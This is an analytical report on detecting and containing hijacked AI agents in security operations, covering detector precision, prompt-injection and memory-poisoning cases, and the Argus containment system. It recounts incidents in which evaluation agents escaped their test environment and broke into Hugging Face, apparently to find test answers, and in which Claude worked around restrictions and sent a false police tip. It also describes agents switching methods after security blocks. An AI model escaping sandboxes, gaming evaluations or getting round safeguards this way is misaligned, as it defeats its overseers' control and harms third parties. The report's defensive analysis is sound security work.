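Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven published evaluations of detectors like these, including those of TraceAegis, Skynet, Trajectory Guard and LlamaFirewall. In the test sets that contained both normal and anomalous sessions, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the sessions. None of the evaluations varied that share, and only one tested attackers who adapted to the detector.

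In DriftNet's test, 45% of the sessions were hijacked and 98% of the alerts were real. By the formula, with the same recall and false positive rate, 58% of the alerts would be real if 2% of sessions were hijacked, and 6% if 0.1% were.

Six of the eleven evaluations also reported no test on a second dataset. Abbasi and colleagues therefore tested how a detector performs with unseen tools and on a different benchmark.

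### New tools

The first of these tests hid a growing share of the tool names in the AgentDrift test sessions. It compared the logistic regression with a version that ignored tool names and with a small neural network that read the tool calls in order.

When all the tools were known, the neural network had the highest AUC, at 0.936, followed by the logistic regression at 0.879 and the version that ignored tool names at 0.830. The order began to reverse when about half of the tool calls involved unknown tools. With every name hidden, the neural network fell to 0.674 and the logistic regression to 0.787, while the version that ignored names stayed at 0.830. A company that chose the neural network for its test score would therefore have had the weakest of the three detectors after replacing its tools.

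False alerts rose even more sharply. With no known tools, the logistic regression flagged 66% of harmless sessions, up from 19%, and the neural network flagged 74%, up from 4.5%. In a company with 10,000 sessions a day, 98% of them harmless, the neural network's false alerts would rise from about 440 to more than 7,200 a day.

The neural network represents every unfamiliar tool with one "unknown" symbol. No training session contained that symbol, so the network had not learned to handle it. The logistic regression received a row of zeros in place of tool counts, which was rare in the training sessions. Abbasi and colleagues largely fixed the neural network by hiding a fifth of the tool names at random during training. Its false positive rate then stayed between 5% and 7% at every level, and its AUC with no known tools was 0.794.

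A rebuilt version of DriftNet reads the text of each step, so it can process unfamiliar tool names. When it was trained on four of the five types of work and tested on the fifth, it kept a good AUC in every case, but its alert threshold no longer suited the new type of work. In medical, coding and web sessions, its false positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11%. In banking, it caught only 35% of hijackings.

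### A second benchmark

Abbasi and colleagues then applied the detectors they had trained on AgentDrift to recorded AgentDojo sessions. None of the detectors ranked hijacked sessions above harmless ones better than chance, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The logistic regression flagged 22.5% of hijacked sessions and 22.4% of harmless ones. Training the same types of detector on AgentDojo instead raised the AUCs to between 0.74 and 0.996, so hijacked and harmless AgentDojo sessions do differ in ways a detector can use. The detectors trained on AgentDrift had apparently learned features that AgentDojo did not share.

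AlignmentCheck, which prompts a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, was the exception. It had an AUC of 0.93 on AgentDojo with either Llama or Claude as the model. Neither version was trained on either benchmark, though Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo.

Its alerts would still be mostly false when attacks are rare. In the table, $R/F$ would have to reach 49 at a prevalence of 2%, and 999 at 0.1%, for half of the alerts to be real.

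| Detector | Test sessions | $R/F$ | Precision at 2% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | AgentDrift | 4 | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| Neural network | AgentDrift | 15 | 24% | 1.5% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 4 | 7.3% | 0.4% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 3 | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 5 | 9.6% | 0.5% |
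| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 23 | 32% | 2.3% |

The best result, 32%, is uncertain because AgentDojo had only 392 harmless sessions. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 59%.

Small test sets are a general problem in this research. A researcher would have to run a detector on about 3,900 harmless sessions without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that its false positive rate is below 0.077%, the level needed at a prevalence of 0.1%. The AgentDrift test had 825 harmless sessions. A detector good enough for a company that is rarely attacked might already exist, but researchers could not confirm it with tests of this size.

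The study has other limits. AgentDrift is artificial, and a single model wrote all of it. The AgentDojo sessions are recordings of older models, and 81% of the hijacked sessions come from GPT-4o. Apart from AlignmentCheck's prompt, the detectors are simple ones that Abbasi and colleagues built, or rebuilt from a published design in the case of DriftNet. The reversal with new tools may be unusually strong in AgentDrift because its five types of work have no tools in common. A similar test within AgentDojo did not consistently reproduce the reversal. These limits affect the values of $R$ and $F$, but any detector with an $R/F$ of 5 would raise mostly false alerts at these prevalences.

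### Coding agents that look like intruders

Most SOCs do not yet run detectors like these, so their alerts about AI agents come mainly from older rules for catching human attackers. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examined a week of these alerts from customers' Windows computers in June 2026. Rules about access to stored credentials accounted for 56% of the blocked activity, and rules about running suspicious code for 29%. Sophos counted affected computers rather than individual alerts, and does not give the total.

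Sophos's examples would worry an analyst. Claude Code used a popular add-on that decrypted the browser's saved data, almost certainly to automate a browsing session. In another case, it closed the user's browser, ran a script that read the browser's stored credentials, and listed the credentials saved in Windows. Cursor, another coding agent, tried to put a script in the folder of programs that start with the computer, and Sophos could not tell why.

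OpenAI's Codex was trying to install Python from the official website. It first used a Windows certificate tool that attackers often misuse for downloads, and Sophos's software blocked the attempt. Codex tried several variations over ten minutes, then switched to a second Windows tool, which a different rule blocked. Sophos notes that changing methods after a block used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely.

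Sophos, which sells the software that raised these alerts, concludes that the rules worked as designed. That conclusion is fair for the credential rules, since reading saved passwords is risky whoever does it, but less convincing for a rule more than five years old that fired because agents format some commands the way malware does.

*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) gives a broader count from Intezer, which sells AI triage. About 73,000 of 16.9 million customer alerts, or 0.43%, involved AI tools or agents, but their monthly number grew almost eightfold between February and June 2026. Fishbein classed 94.1% of the 73,000 as noise, 5.8% as real security risks without an attack, and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, as real attacks.

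The real attacks were phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait, and none came through a company's own agent. A rule named "Ransomware Operations detected" fired falsely on the genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop app. Intezer's software closed 82% of the AI-related alerts automatically and sent 5.4% to a person. Intezer sells automatic triage, so it benefits from finding that most alerts are noise, but Sophos's examples also support that finding.

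### Sessions with the permission prompts switched off

The main risk in Fishbein's 5.8% was people running coding agents with permission prompts disabled, so the agents acted without asking. In the cases Fishbein examined, the developers were doing legitimate work. This setting was also the largest single source of false alarms.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts off. About 62% of users have used this setting or told Claude Code to stop asking about certain shell commands. A rule that raised an alert for every session started with the prompts off would flag about 2,500 of every 10,000 sessions. Even if every hijacking happened in one of these sessions, the rule's $R/F$ would be only about 4, no better than the logistic regression's.

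Leaving the permission prompts on may not help much either, because users approve 97% of them. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check. Still, a SOC should not treat a user's approval as strong evidence that an action was safe.

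### Why the field data cannot show that hijacking is rare

It is tempting to conclude from Intezer's data that hijackings hardly ever happen. But the number of hijackings that investigators confirm is roughly

$$N \times \pi \times r \times v$$

where $N$ is the number of sessions, $\pi$ is the share that attackers hijack, $r$ is the chance that a hijacking triggers a rule, and $v$ is the chance that the investigator then recognises it. If $r$ or $v$ is close to zero, the count will be close to zero however common hijackings are.

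$r$ is probably low. The rules flag actions typical of intruders, such as dumping passwords, whereas the hijacked mail assistant searched a mailbox and sent an email. In ShadowLeak, the agent ran on the provider's servers, where a customer's endpoint software records nothing.

The value of $v$ may also be low. In one of Fishbein's cases, Cursor ran a known technique for extracting passwords from memory, apparently while debugging. If an instruction planted in a web page had caused this, the endpoint records could look the same. Fishbein advises investigators to ask why an agent ran such a tool and whether an attacker had exploited it, but they need the agent trace to find out.

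The data are better evidence about cruder attacks. If attackers were often using hijacked coding agents to install known malware, some of the 73,000 alerts should have led to a confirmed case.

Uber's system collects users' prompts, the agent's reasoning and its tool calls, which endpoint rules lack. Analysts judged 49% of its alerts to be false and 34% to be real problems. They judged the other 17% to be real but harmless, and most of these were authorised security tests. Uber built the system for its own use, so it had less reason than a vendor to exaggerate the results, but Li and colleagues were still evaluating their own work.

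This is close to Axelsson's target of one false alarm in two, but most of the real problems were not hijackings. The most common problem, an employee or agent exposing passwords or keys outside the company, happens fairly often. Li and colleagues describe most other kinds of attack as exceedingly rare, and the hijackings they report catching were staged. Precision for hijackings alone could therefore be far lower. In their benchmark test, the system caught 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms in 260 harmless tasks. The true false positive rate could still be about 1.2%, which would give a precision of 5% or 6% at a prevalence of 0.1%.

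### How far the remedies would move the numbers

Fishbein's first recommendation is to tune the older rules, which can greatly shorten the queue. At one customer, a single rule that fired on a coding agent setting up its command line produced more than half of the alerts rated critical across Intezer's data. If tuning removed nine-tenths of the noise, Intezer's 73,000 alerts would fall to about 11,000. The share that were real attacks would rise from 0.02% to only about 0.13%, and the rules would catch no more hijackings than before.

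A Hacker News article on the Sophos data suggests limiting exceptions to the agent's own processes, its working folder or downloads with a good reputation, and leaving the credential rules unchanged. Those rules accounted for 56% of the blocked activity in Sophos's count. Limiting exceptions this way is also safer because a hijacked agent runs under the same process name as a harmless one, so any exception made for the agent would apply to both.

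Tuning a detector that reads agent traces is harder. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes monitors for agents that malfunction without an attacker. When researchers set up one monitor on one language model and moved it to another, it did no better than chance and raised alarms in 75% of healthy runs. After they recalibrated it on the new model, its AUC was 0.885. A SOC would seldom have enough confirmed hijackings to recalibrate a detector this way. Abbasi and colleagues reset alert thresholds using 200 unlabelled sessions from the new type of work. This reduced the logistic regression's false positive rate from 50–72% to 22–31%, but the neural network then caught only 12–27% of hijackings.

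Giving each agent its own identity lets a SOC pick out the agents that need close monitoring. Suppose attackers hijack 20 of 10,000 sessions, all among the 1,000 in which an agent reads outside text and can also send data out. Running the logistic regression on every session would catch 15 of the hijackings and produce about 1,900 false alerts, a precision of 0.8%. If the SOC could identify those 1,000 sessions and monitored only them, it would catch the same 15 with about 190 false alerts, a precision of 7.6%. It would lose this gain if it chose the wrong agents. For example, a SOC might have left out Cline's triage agent because its access looked narrow.

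Isolating agents can make a company much safer while increasing the share of its alerts that are false. Fishbein suggests running agents in a container or virtual machine, away from the user's passwords, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends isolated environments even when its automated check is on. If isolation reduced successful hijackings from 2% of sessions to 0.2%, the logistic regression's precision would fall from 7.6% to 0.8%, because there would be fewer real attacks to find. Isolation can also provide better alerts, since an agent that tries to reach something outside its container has broken a clear rule. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that every new capability needs extra configuration, and that tasks requiring network access break the isolation.

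A second check on flagged actions has the best measured effect. Anthropic's automated check starts with a quick filter. In 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees, the filter flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. The check then re-examines only the flagged actions, with more reasoning, which reduced that share to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. That figure comes from only 52 real cases, in which an agent had overstepped its instructions with no attacker involved.

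Overall, the second check raised $R/F$ about 19-fold. If a second check did the same for the logistic regression, precision would rise from 7.6% to about 61% at a prevalence of 2%, and from 0.4% to about 7% at 0.1%. However, hijackings might be harder to recheck than overeager actions.

These rates are also per tool call. If errors were independent, a 0.4% rate would produce at least one false alarm in about 8% of 20-call sessions. Anthropic keeps most false alarms from reaching people by returning the blocked action to the agent, which usually finds another way to do its task. A person gets involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A SOC could log single blocks and raise an alert only for repeated ones, though it would then miss a hijacked agent that succeeded after one or two blocked attempts.

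Combining separate alerts into one case can have a similar effect if the alerts are independent, but often they are not. In Elastic's macOS case, one ordinary request from the developer could have explained the whole sequence.

Finally, a SOC can rank its alerts and read as many as it has time for, starting at the top, where alerts are more likely to be real. At a prevalence of 2%, the logistic regression's precision averages 23% over its whole ranking, compared with 7.6% at its normal threshold. The neural network's averages 38%. But one analyst spending ten minutes on each alert can read only 48 in an eight-hour shift. If attackers hijack 200 sessions that day, the analyst will find only 24% of them even if all 48 alerts are real. If attackers hijack ten, the analyst could find them all, but only if the detector ranks them above nearly all of the 9,990 harmless sessions.

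## Whether the response can come in time

An analyst who finds the one real hijacking among a night's alerts still has to stop the agent, and the time available varies widely. After reading the stranger's message, the hijacked mail assistant needed only two tool calls to find the contract prices and send them, which might take a few seconds. The Cline intruder waited 20 days before publishing the rogue release.

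### Five ways to stop an agent

The table runs from the fastest and least disruptive step to the slowest and most disruptive.

| Step | What it stops | What it leaves | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one tool call | That action, if the block comes before the tool runs | The planted text is still in the session, so the agent may try another route. | The agent retries or skips a step, and the user may not notice. |
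| Pause the session | All further calls in that session | Sent emails, programs the agent has already started, and notes it has saved to memory | One task waits until someone resumes it. |
| Revoke the agent's tokens | New logins with those tokens, from anywhere | Data the attacker has copied, and any other passwords or keys the agent has read | Every job that shares the tokens fails until someone issues new ones. |
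| Isolate the machine | Traffic between that machine and the rest of the network | Stolen credentials in use elsewhere, and agents that run on a provider's servers | Everyone who uses the machine loses it. |
| Disable the agent everywhere | Every session, including hijacked ones that nobody has flagged | Data that has already left, and planted text waiting in mailboxes and memory | The agent's work stops across the company. |

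Responders can easily overlook an agent's stored memory. Some assistants save notes for later sessions, and an attacker can use an email to plant a note such as "always copy invoices to this address". The note stays in memory after the session ends and is loaded into the next one. The SOC therefore has to delete both the note and the email, and check whether other agents have read the same email.

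Revoking tokens works only if the SOC revokes the right ones. Cline deleted the wrong npm token, and most of the GitHub tokens exposed in the Nx attack still worked a day after GitHub hid them. A hijacked agent may also have read credentials that belong to other people or systems. Responders need to revoke those as well as the agent's own tokens, and they need the results in the agent trace to identify them. If the mail assistant uses the purchasing manager's account, revoking its access may also log her out.

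None of the five steps can recall data that has already reached an attacker.

### Checks before an action and audits after it

A check before an action holds the tool call until a rule, a model or a person approves it. This can prevent the first theft, but it also delays harmless calls, and the decision has to be based on the agent's steps so far. An audit is done from the record after the agent has acted. It can take longer, compare the whole session with the user's request and use later steps to explain earlier ones, but it can at best limit further harm.

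How much an audit saves depends on whether the harm comes all at once. If an audit runs every $T$ minutes and responders need $d$ minutes to stop an agent it flags, a hijacking that starts at a random time continues for an average of

$$\frac{T}{2}+d$$

minutes. With hourly audits and a 30-minute response, that is an hour. An agent that forwards one customer file a minute would leak about 60 files before it stopped, which is bad but much better than a whole night's worth. An agent that needs one email to leak the contract prices would finish long before the audit.

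OpenAI uses a check of the first kind in its coding agent, Codex. A second model reviews tool calls that need elevated permissions and blocks risky ones or asks the user. The drawback of checking only risky calls and leaving reads to an audit is that reading a password is harmless in itself but makes the next network connection much more dangerous.

### How Argus combines the two

Argus, the kernel-level defence that Kashyap and colleagues described in November 2026, connects the two kinds of check. It first records what the user typed, then uses a language model to list the files and internet hosts named in the request and what the agent may do with each. Text that the agent reads later cannot add to this list, even if the agent repeats it.

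Argus then holds four kinds of action until it has authorised them: sending data over the network, changing files outside the task's folder, deleting files that existed before the session, and signalling programs outside the agent's own. It lets other actions, such as reading a file or starting a program, go ahead at once. It judges some of these afterwards, mainly those that touch sensitive files, and logs the rest.

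Kashyap and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to fix a failing test. Planted text in a file makes the agent read a cloud credential and upload it. Argus allows the read but marks the program that performed it as having touched sensitive data. The mark follows the data into the upload program. When that program tries to connect to a host the user never mentioned, Argus holds the connection while a separate language model checks whether the upload fits the user's request. The model finds that it does not, so Argus kills the upload program and leaves the agent running. The agent sees a failed command and can go back to fixing the test.

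The separate model must be at least 70% confident to approve an action. If no verdict arrives in time, Argus kills the waiting program, so a fault in the monitor stops work instead of letting an attack through. After ten such interventions, Argus ends the whole session. Ending it at the first violation would be simpler, but would let an attacker force restarts at will.

To test this, Kashyap and colleagues built ORBIT, a benchmark in which agents run real shell commands and the operating system's records show whether an attack took place. It has 126 attack runs of nine types and 43 harmless runs. Across four models, Argus stopped an average of 74.1% of attacks, ranging from 61.1% to 100% depending on the model. The agents still completed between 96.8% and 98.4% of users' tasks.

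The high completion rates suggest that containment can disrupt little work when it removes one program instead of the whole session. The test provides weaker evidence about false alarms. Even if Argus had stopped nothing in 43 harmless runs, it could still wrongly disrupt about 7% of such runs. On average, one attack in four got through a system that can hold an action before it takes effect, so a company would still need someone to respond afterwards.

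Argus also needs access to the Linux machine that runs the agent, so a company cannot attach it to an assistant on a provider's servers. Because Argus authorises network traffic by destination, a hijacked agent might still send a stolen file through a mail service that its task requires.

### Two and a half days at Hugging Face

The best record of how quickly defenders respond to AI agents comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. No outside attacker had hijacked them, but to Hugging Face's defenders they were intruders. Both companies later published detailed timelines.

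The recorded activity ran from 9 to 13 July. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian IT company noze, puts the first action at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. The agents spent much of the first two days preparing outside Hugging Face. The times in the table come from noze's summary and OpenAI's technical report.

| Time (UTC) | Event at Hugging Face | Time since the first command |
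|---|---|---|
| Saturday 11 July, 04:38 | A worker, one of the machines that process datasets, discloses internal settings | 11.5 hours before |
| 11 July, 16:07 | The agents run their first command on a worker | 0 |
| 11 July, 19:53 | They control the machine underneath a worker | Under 4 hours |
| 11 July, between 22:43 and about midnight | They gain administrator-level access to several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together | 6.5 to 8 hours |
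| Early on 12 July | They have both administrative and machine-level access across several clusters | Under 13 hours |
| Monday 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after the security team cuts network access | 46 hours |

On 11 July, Hugging Face's investigators counted 7,677 actions, an average of one every 11 seconds. During a ten-minute triage of one alert, the agents would have taken about 50 more. Most of the actions achieved nothing. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* points out that so many failed attempts can both reveal an attack and hide its important steps.

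Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion by correlating several signals, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, which credits the language models that triage its security records. This is field evidence for AI triage, but the company was describing its own breach and had some reason to present its defences well.

The triage system failed at the next step. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), which summarises the technical timeline Hugging Face published on 27 July, says that an AI security agent connected the signals but rated them too low to page the person on call. noze agrees about the rating but says that the signals were never connected during the attack. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the incident, adds in an article for SANS that each of the early probes was too weak on its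 own to trigger escalation.

Neither ZenML nor noze gives the time of the first alert, so it is impossible to say how much of the 46 hours was lost to the low rating. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests people began to respond on Monday. The agents had made most of their progress over the weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

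Human responders could have acted in time against this attack if they had been paged sooner. If a responder had shut down the dataset service within three hours of the first command, the agents would not yet have controlled the machine it ran on. If the first leak of settings had triggered a page, responders would have had more than 11 hours before the agents ran any command.

Once the team started work, it shut down the vulnerable part of the dataset service and cut internal network access. It then replaced credentials, including some for clusters the agents had not entered. According to Lee, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because responders could not distinguish harmless test code left by the agents from real malware. Two days of access therefore made the response far more disruptive than shutting down one service early would have been.

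Safety filters also delayed the investigation. Responders asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack commands, but the providers' filters blocked the requests. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model run on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Lee advises companies to test such a model before they need it. A SOC that uses AI to examine a hijacked agent's trace could face the same refusals.

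### The alerts at OpenAI

Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its systems, but only OpenAI could stop the agents themselves. OpenAI had several chances.

On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's internal research network. Responders traced the activity to the same type of evaluation and found agents using an internal software store to pass messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

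The agents then overloaded the store, which went down late on 4 July. OpenAI found evidence of a compromise on 5 July, took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route they had used. These sensible steps dealt with the software but left the agents' behaviour unchanged. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the messages at the time. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet just after midnight that night.

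The alert that finally led to a shutdown, about unusual use of accounts inside OpenAI, came on 19 July at 12:03 UTC, after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, at 14:43, agents were using stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, and at 15:59 they gained full control of a machine. Pausing the runs within an hour of the alert would have come before both events.

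Material left behind by earlier agents was part of the problem on 19 July. Agents running on a different model found a stored signing key and the code to use it, and created a new administrator token. Revoking old tokens would not have prevented this, because anyone with the key could make more. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 storage areas used for messages.

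When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, it still did not know that its own agents had broken into the company. On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's investigation had found. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the break-in. When OpenAI learned this, it discovered the link, a week after the last recorded action at Hugging Face.

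OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It believes the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also ran its Codex reviewer on records of the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Both results are plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made these checks after it knew what to look for, and it has an interest in showing that its current safeguards would have worked. An early alert may also not be enough, because the monitoring worked in June and people still decided to let the run continue.

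Anthropic took longer to detect and report an incident. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case in July, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

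Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents a repeat but cannot withdraw a form an agent has already submitted. A check before submission might have stopped the tip. An audit that night could at least have let Anthropic warn the police the next day.

### What an hour can prevent

OpenAI's new procedure gives a useful standard for a fast human response. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag something worrying. If those staff cannot conclusively rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity, which puts containment about an hour after detection.

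| Case | Time available | Could a response within an hour prevent the main harm? |
|---|---|---|
| The hijacked mail assistant | Seconds between reading the message and sending the prices | No |
| An AI-led intrusion in May 2026 | Under an hour from break-in to a stolen database | Probably not |
| Hugging Face | Under 4 hours from the first command to control of a machine, under 13 to several clusters | Yes, if the first command raises an alert |
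| OpenAI on 19 July | 2 hours 40 minutes from the alert to the reading of 956 secrets | Yes |
| Cline | Three days from the hijacking to the first strange build failures, 20 to the rogue release | Yes, easily |

The May case comes from Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*, which describes an intrusion that the security company Sysdig observed. The attacker was using their own agent, so the case shows how fast an AI-led intrusion can be, but not how fast a SOC would have to catch a hijacked agent.

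People seem to have enough time to respond when a hijacking turns into an ordinary intrusion, because the attacker has to find his way around. They don't have enough time when the attacker misuses the agent's existing permissions, since an agent like the mail assistant already has access to everything he wants. For such agents, either an automatic response has to stop the tool call before it runs, or permissions set in advance have to make the call impossible.

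Security vendors promise responses much faster than an hour. Mitiga's *Under 3 Minutes* describes how the company is rebuilding its product to complete its share of the response, including triage, in less than three minutes. That would be fast enough for every case in the table except the first. But this is still a goal, and it excludes the customer's share of the response, which may include finding someone with permission to cut off the agent.

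### When software should act without asking

Cyera's *Agentic attacks are no longer hypothetical* argues that people should lead the response even when AI investigates at machine speed. Cyera sells data security software meant to inform such decisions. The argument has merit, because an analyst may know that the agent is halfway through running the payroll, and stopping it then could do more harm than a small leak.

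The choice can be written as a comparison of costs. Let $p$ be the chance that an alert is real, $H$ the harm that acting now would prevent and waiting for a person would not, and $D$ the cost of a needless stop. Software should act at once when

$$pH>(1-p)D, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{D}{D+H}$$

Suppose acting at once would prevent £50,000 of harm. If needlessly pausing one session costs £20, a pause is worthwhile when the chance of a real attack is above about 1 in 2,500. If needlessly disabling the agent across the company costs £40,000, the chance has to be above 44%, and few hijacking alerts will be that reliable. Once the prices have leaked, $H$ covers only what the agent might do next, so the same automatic pause is worth less.

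This favours automatic action for the first two steps in most cases, because staff can resume a paused session in minutes but can't recall a stolen file. Revoking tokens can also be automatic if the agent has its own identity and no other job depends on it. Isolating a shared server or disabling an agent everywhere is better left to a person, unless several independent signals point to a spreading attack.

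Pausing a session does little harm only if someone reviews it soon. A detector that flags 2,000 sessions a day would pause more than 600 during an eight-hour night shift, and one analyst could review 48 of them. By morning, hundreds of jobs would be unfinished, and the company would be strongly tempted to turn off the pauses. It would be better to pause only before risky calls and have a second automated check release the obvious false alarms.

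Some pauses are also hard to undo cleanly. If an agent stops after moving a customer's records but before updating the index that points to them, the index still points to the old location. Developers can reduce this problem by making agents finish or reverse a step before they stop, but a SOC needs to know which agents work that way. The SOC should also save a copy of a session before ending it, since the planted text may exist nowhere else.

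### Who can stop an agent at night

A night analyst who is sure that an agent has been hijacked may still lack the authority to act. Lee recommends that every agent have a named human owner and that somebody be given authority in advance to shut it down. This matters most for companies that outsource the night shift. If the outside analyst is only allowed to phone the customer, and the customer's on-call engineer takes 40 minutes to answer and log in, most of the hour has gone.

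Authority to stop the run would not by itself have stopped OpenAI's agents in June, because the responders considered stopping it and advised against it. Under the new procedure, staff need conclusive evidence to let an evaluation continue past 30 minutes, whereas previously it continued unless they had a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if paged staff do not respond.

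An evaluation is easy to pause because no customer is waiting for it. If a company applied the same default to an agent handling refunds or deliveries, each false alarm would delay orders. The company could still use the principle with different limits. For example, the night analyst could pause any single agent session without asking, revoke an agent's tokens after telling its owner, and isolate a shared server only with approval. If the approver did not answer within 15 minutes, the analyst would be allowed to go ahead, so that a missed call would not have the same effect as a refusal.

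Human approvers also have to check each action instead of approving it out of habit. Testers who were awake and paid to work still approved most of the dangerous commands Anthropic planted. An engineer woken at three in the morning will need one screen that shows the user's request, the suspicious call, the proposed containment step, and the harm that could result from wrongly approving or rejecting that step.

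### What rehearsals and real shutdowns show

Most published rehearsals test the software but not the people who respond to its alerts. OpenAI's replays show whether a monitor would have raised an alert, but not whether a tired responder would have acted on it. Mitiga's *Hugging Face Agentic Attack* describes how the company modelled the intrusion against its own platform and scored the result itself, so the exercise is closer to a demonstration than an independent test.

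OpenAI's real shutdowns are more informative. On 5 July, it opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC and took the compromised store offline the same day, so within about four hours. Two weeks later, despite that experience, it took more than five hours to begin stopping the runs after a less obvious alert.

Disabling the agents everywhere took even longer. OpenAI staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models, but on 29 July they found a little-used version from the same family and shut that down too. By then, OpenAI had outside experts and its executives' full attention. An ordinary company with agents on laptops, in cloud services and inside other firms' products is unlikely to do better without a tested list of where all its agents run.

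A rehearsal can expose this kind of gap before an attack. The SOC could plant a harmless instruction for a test agent on a Saturday night, then time how long the right person takes to get the page, find the agent's owner and cut off the agent's access. The exercise should end with an attempt to use the revoked token, since a test login would have shown Cline that its stolen npm token still worked.
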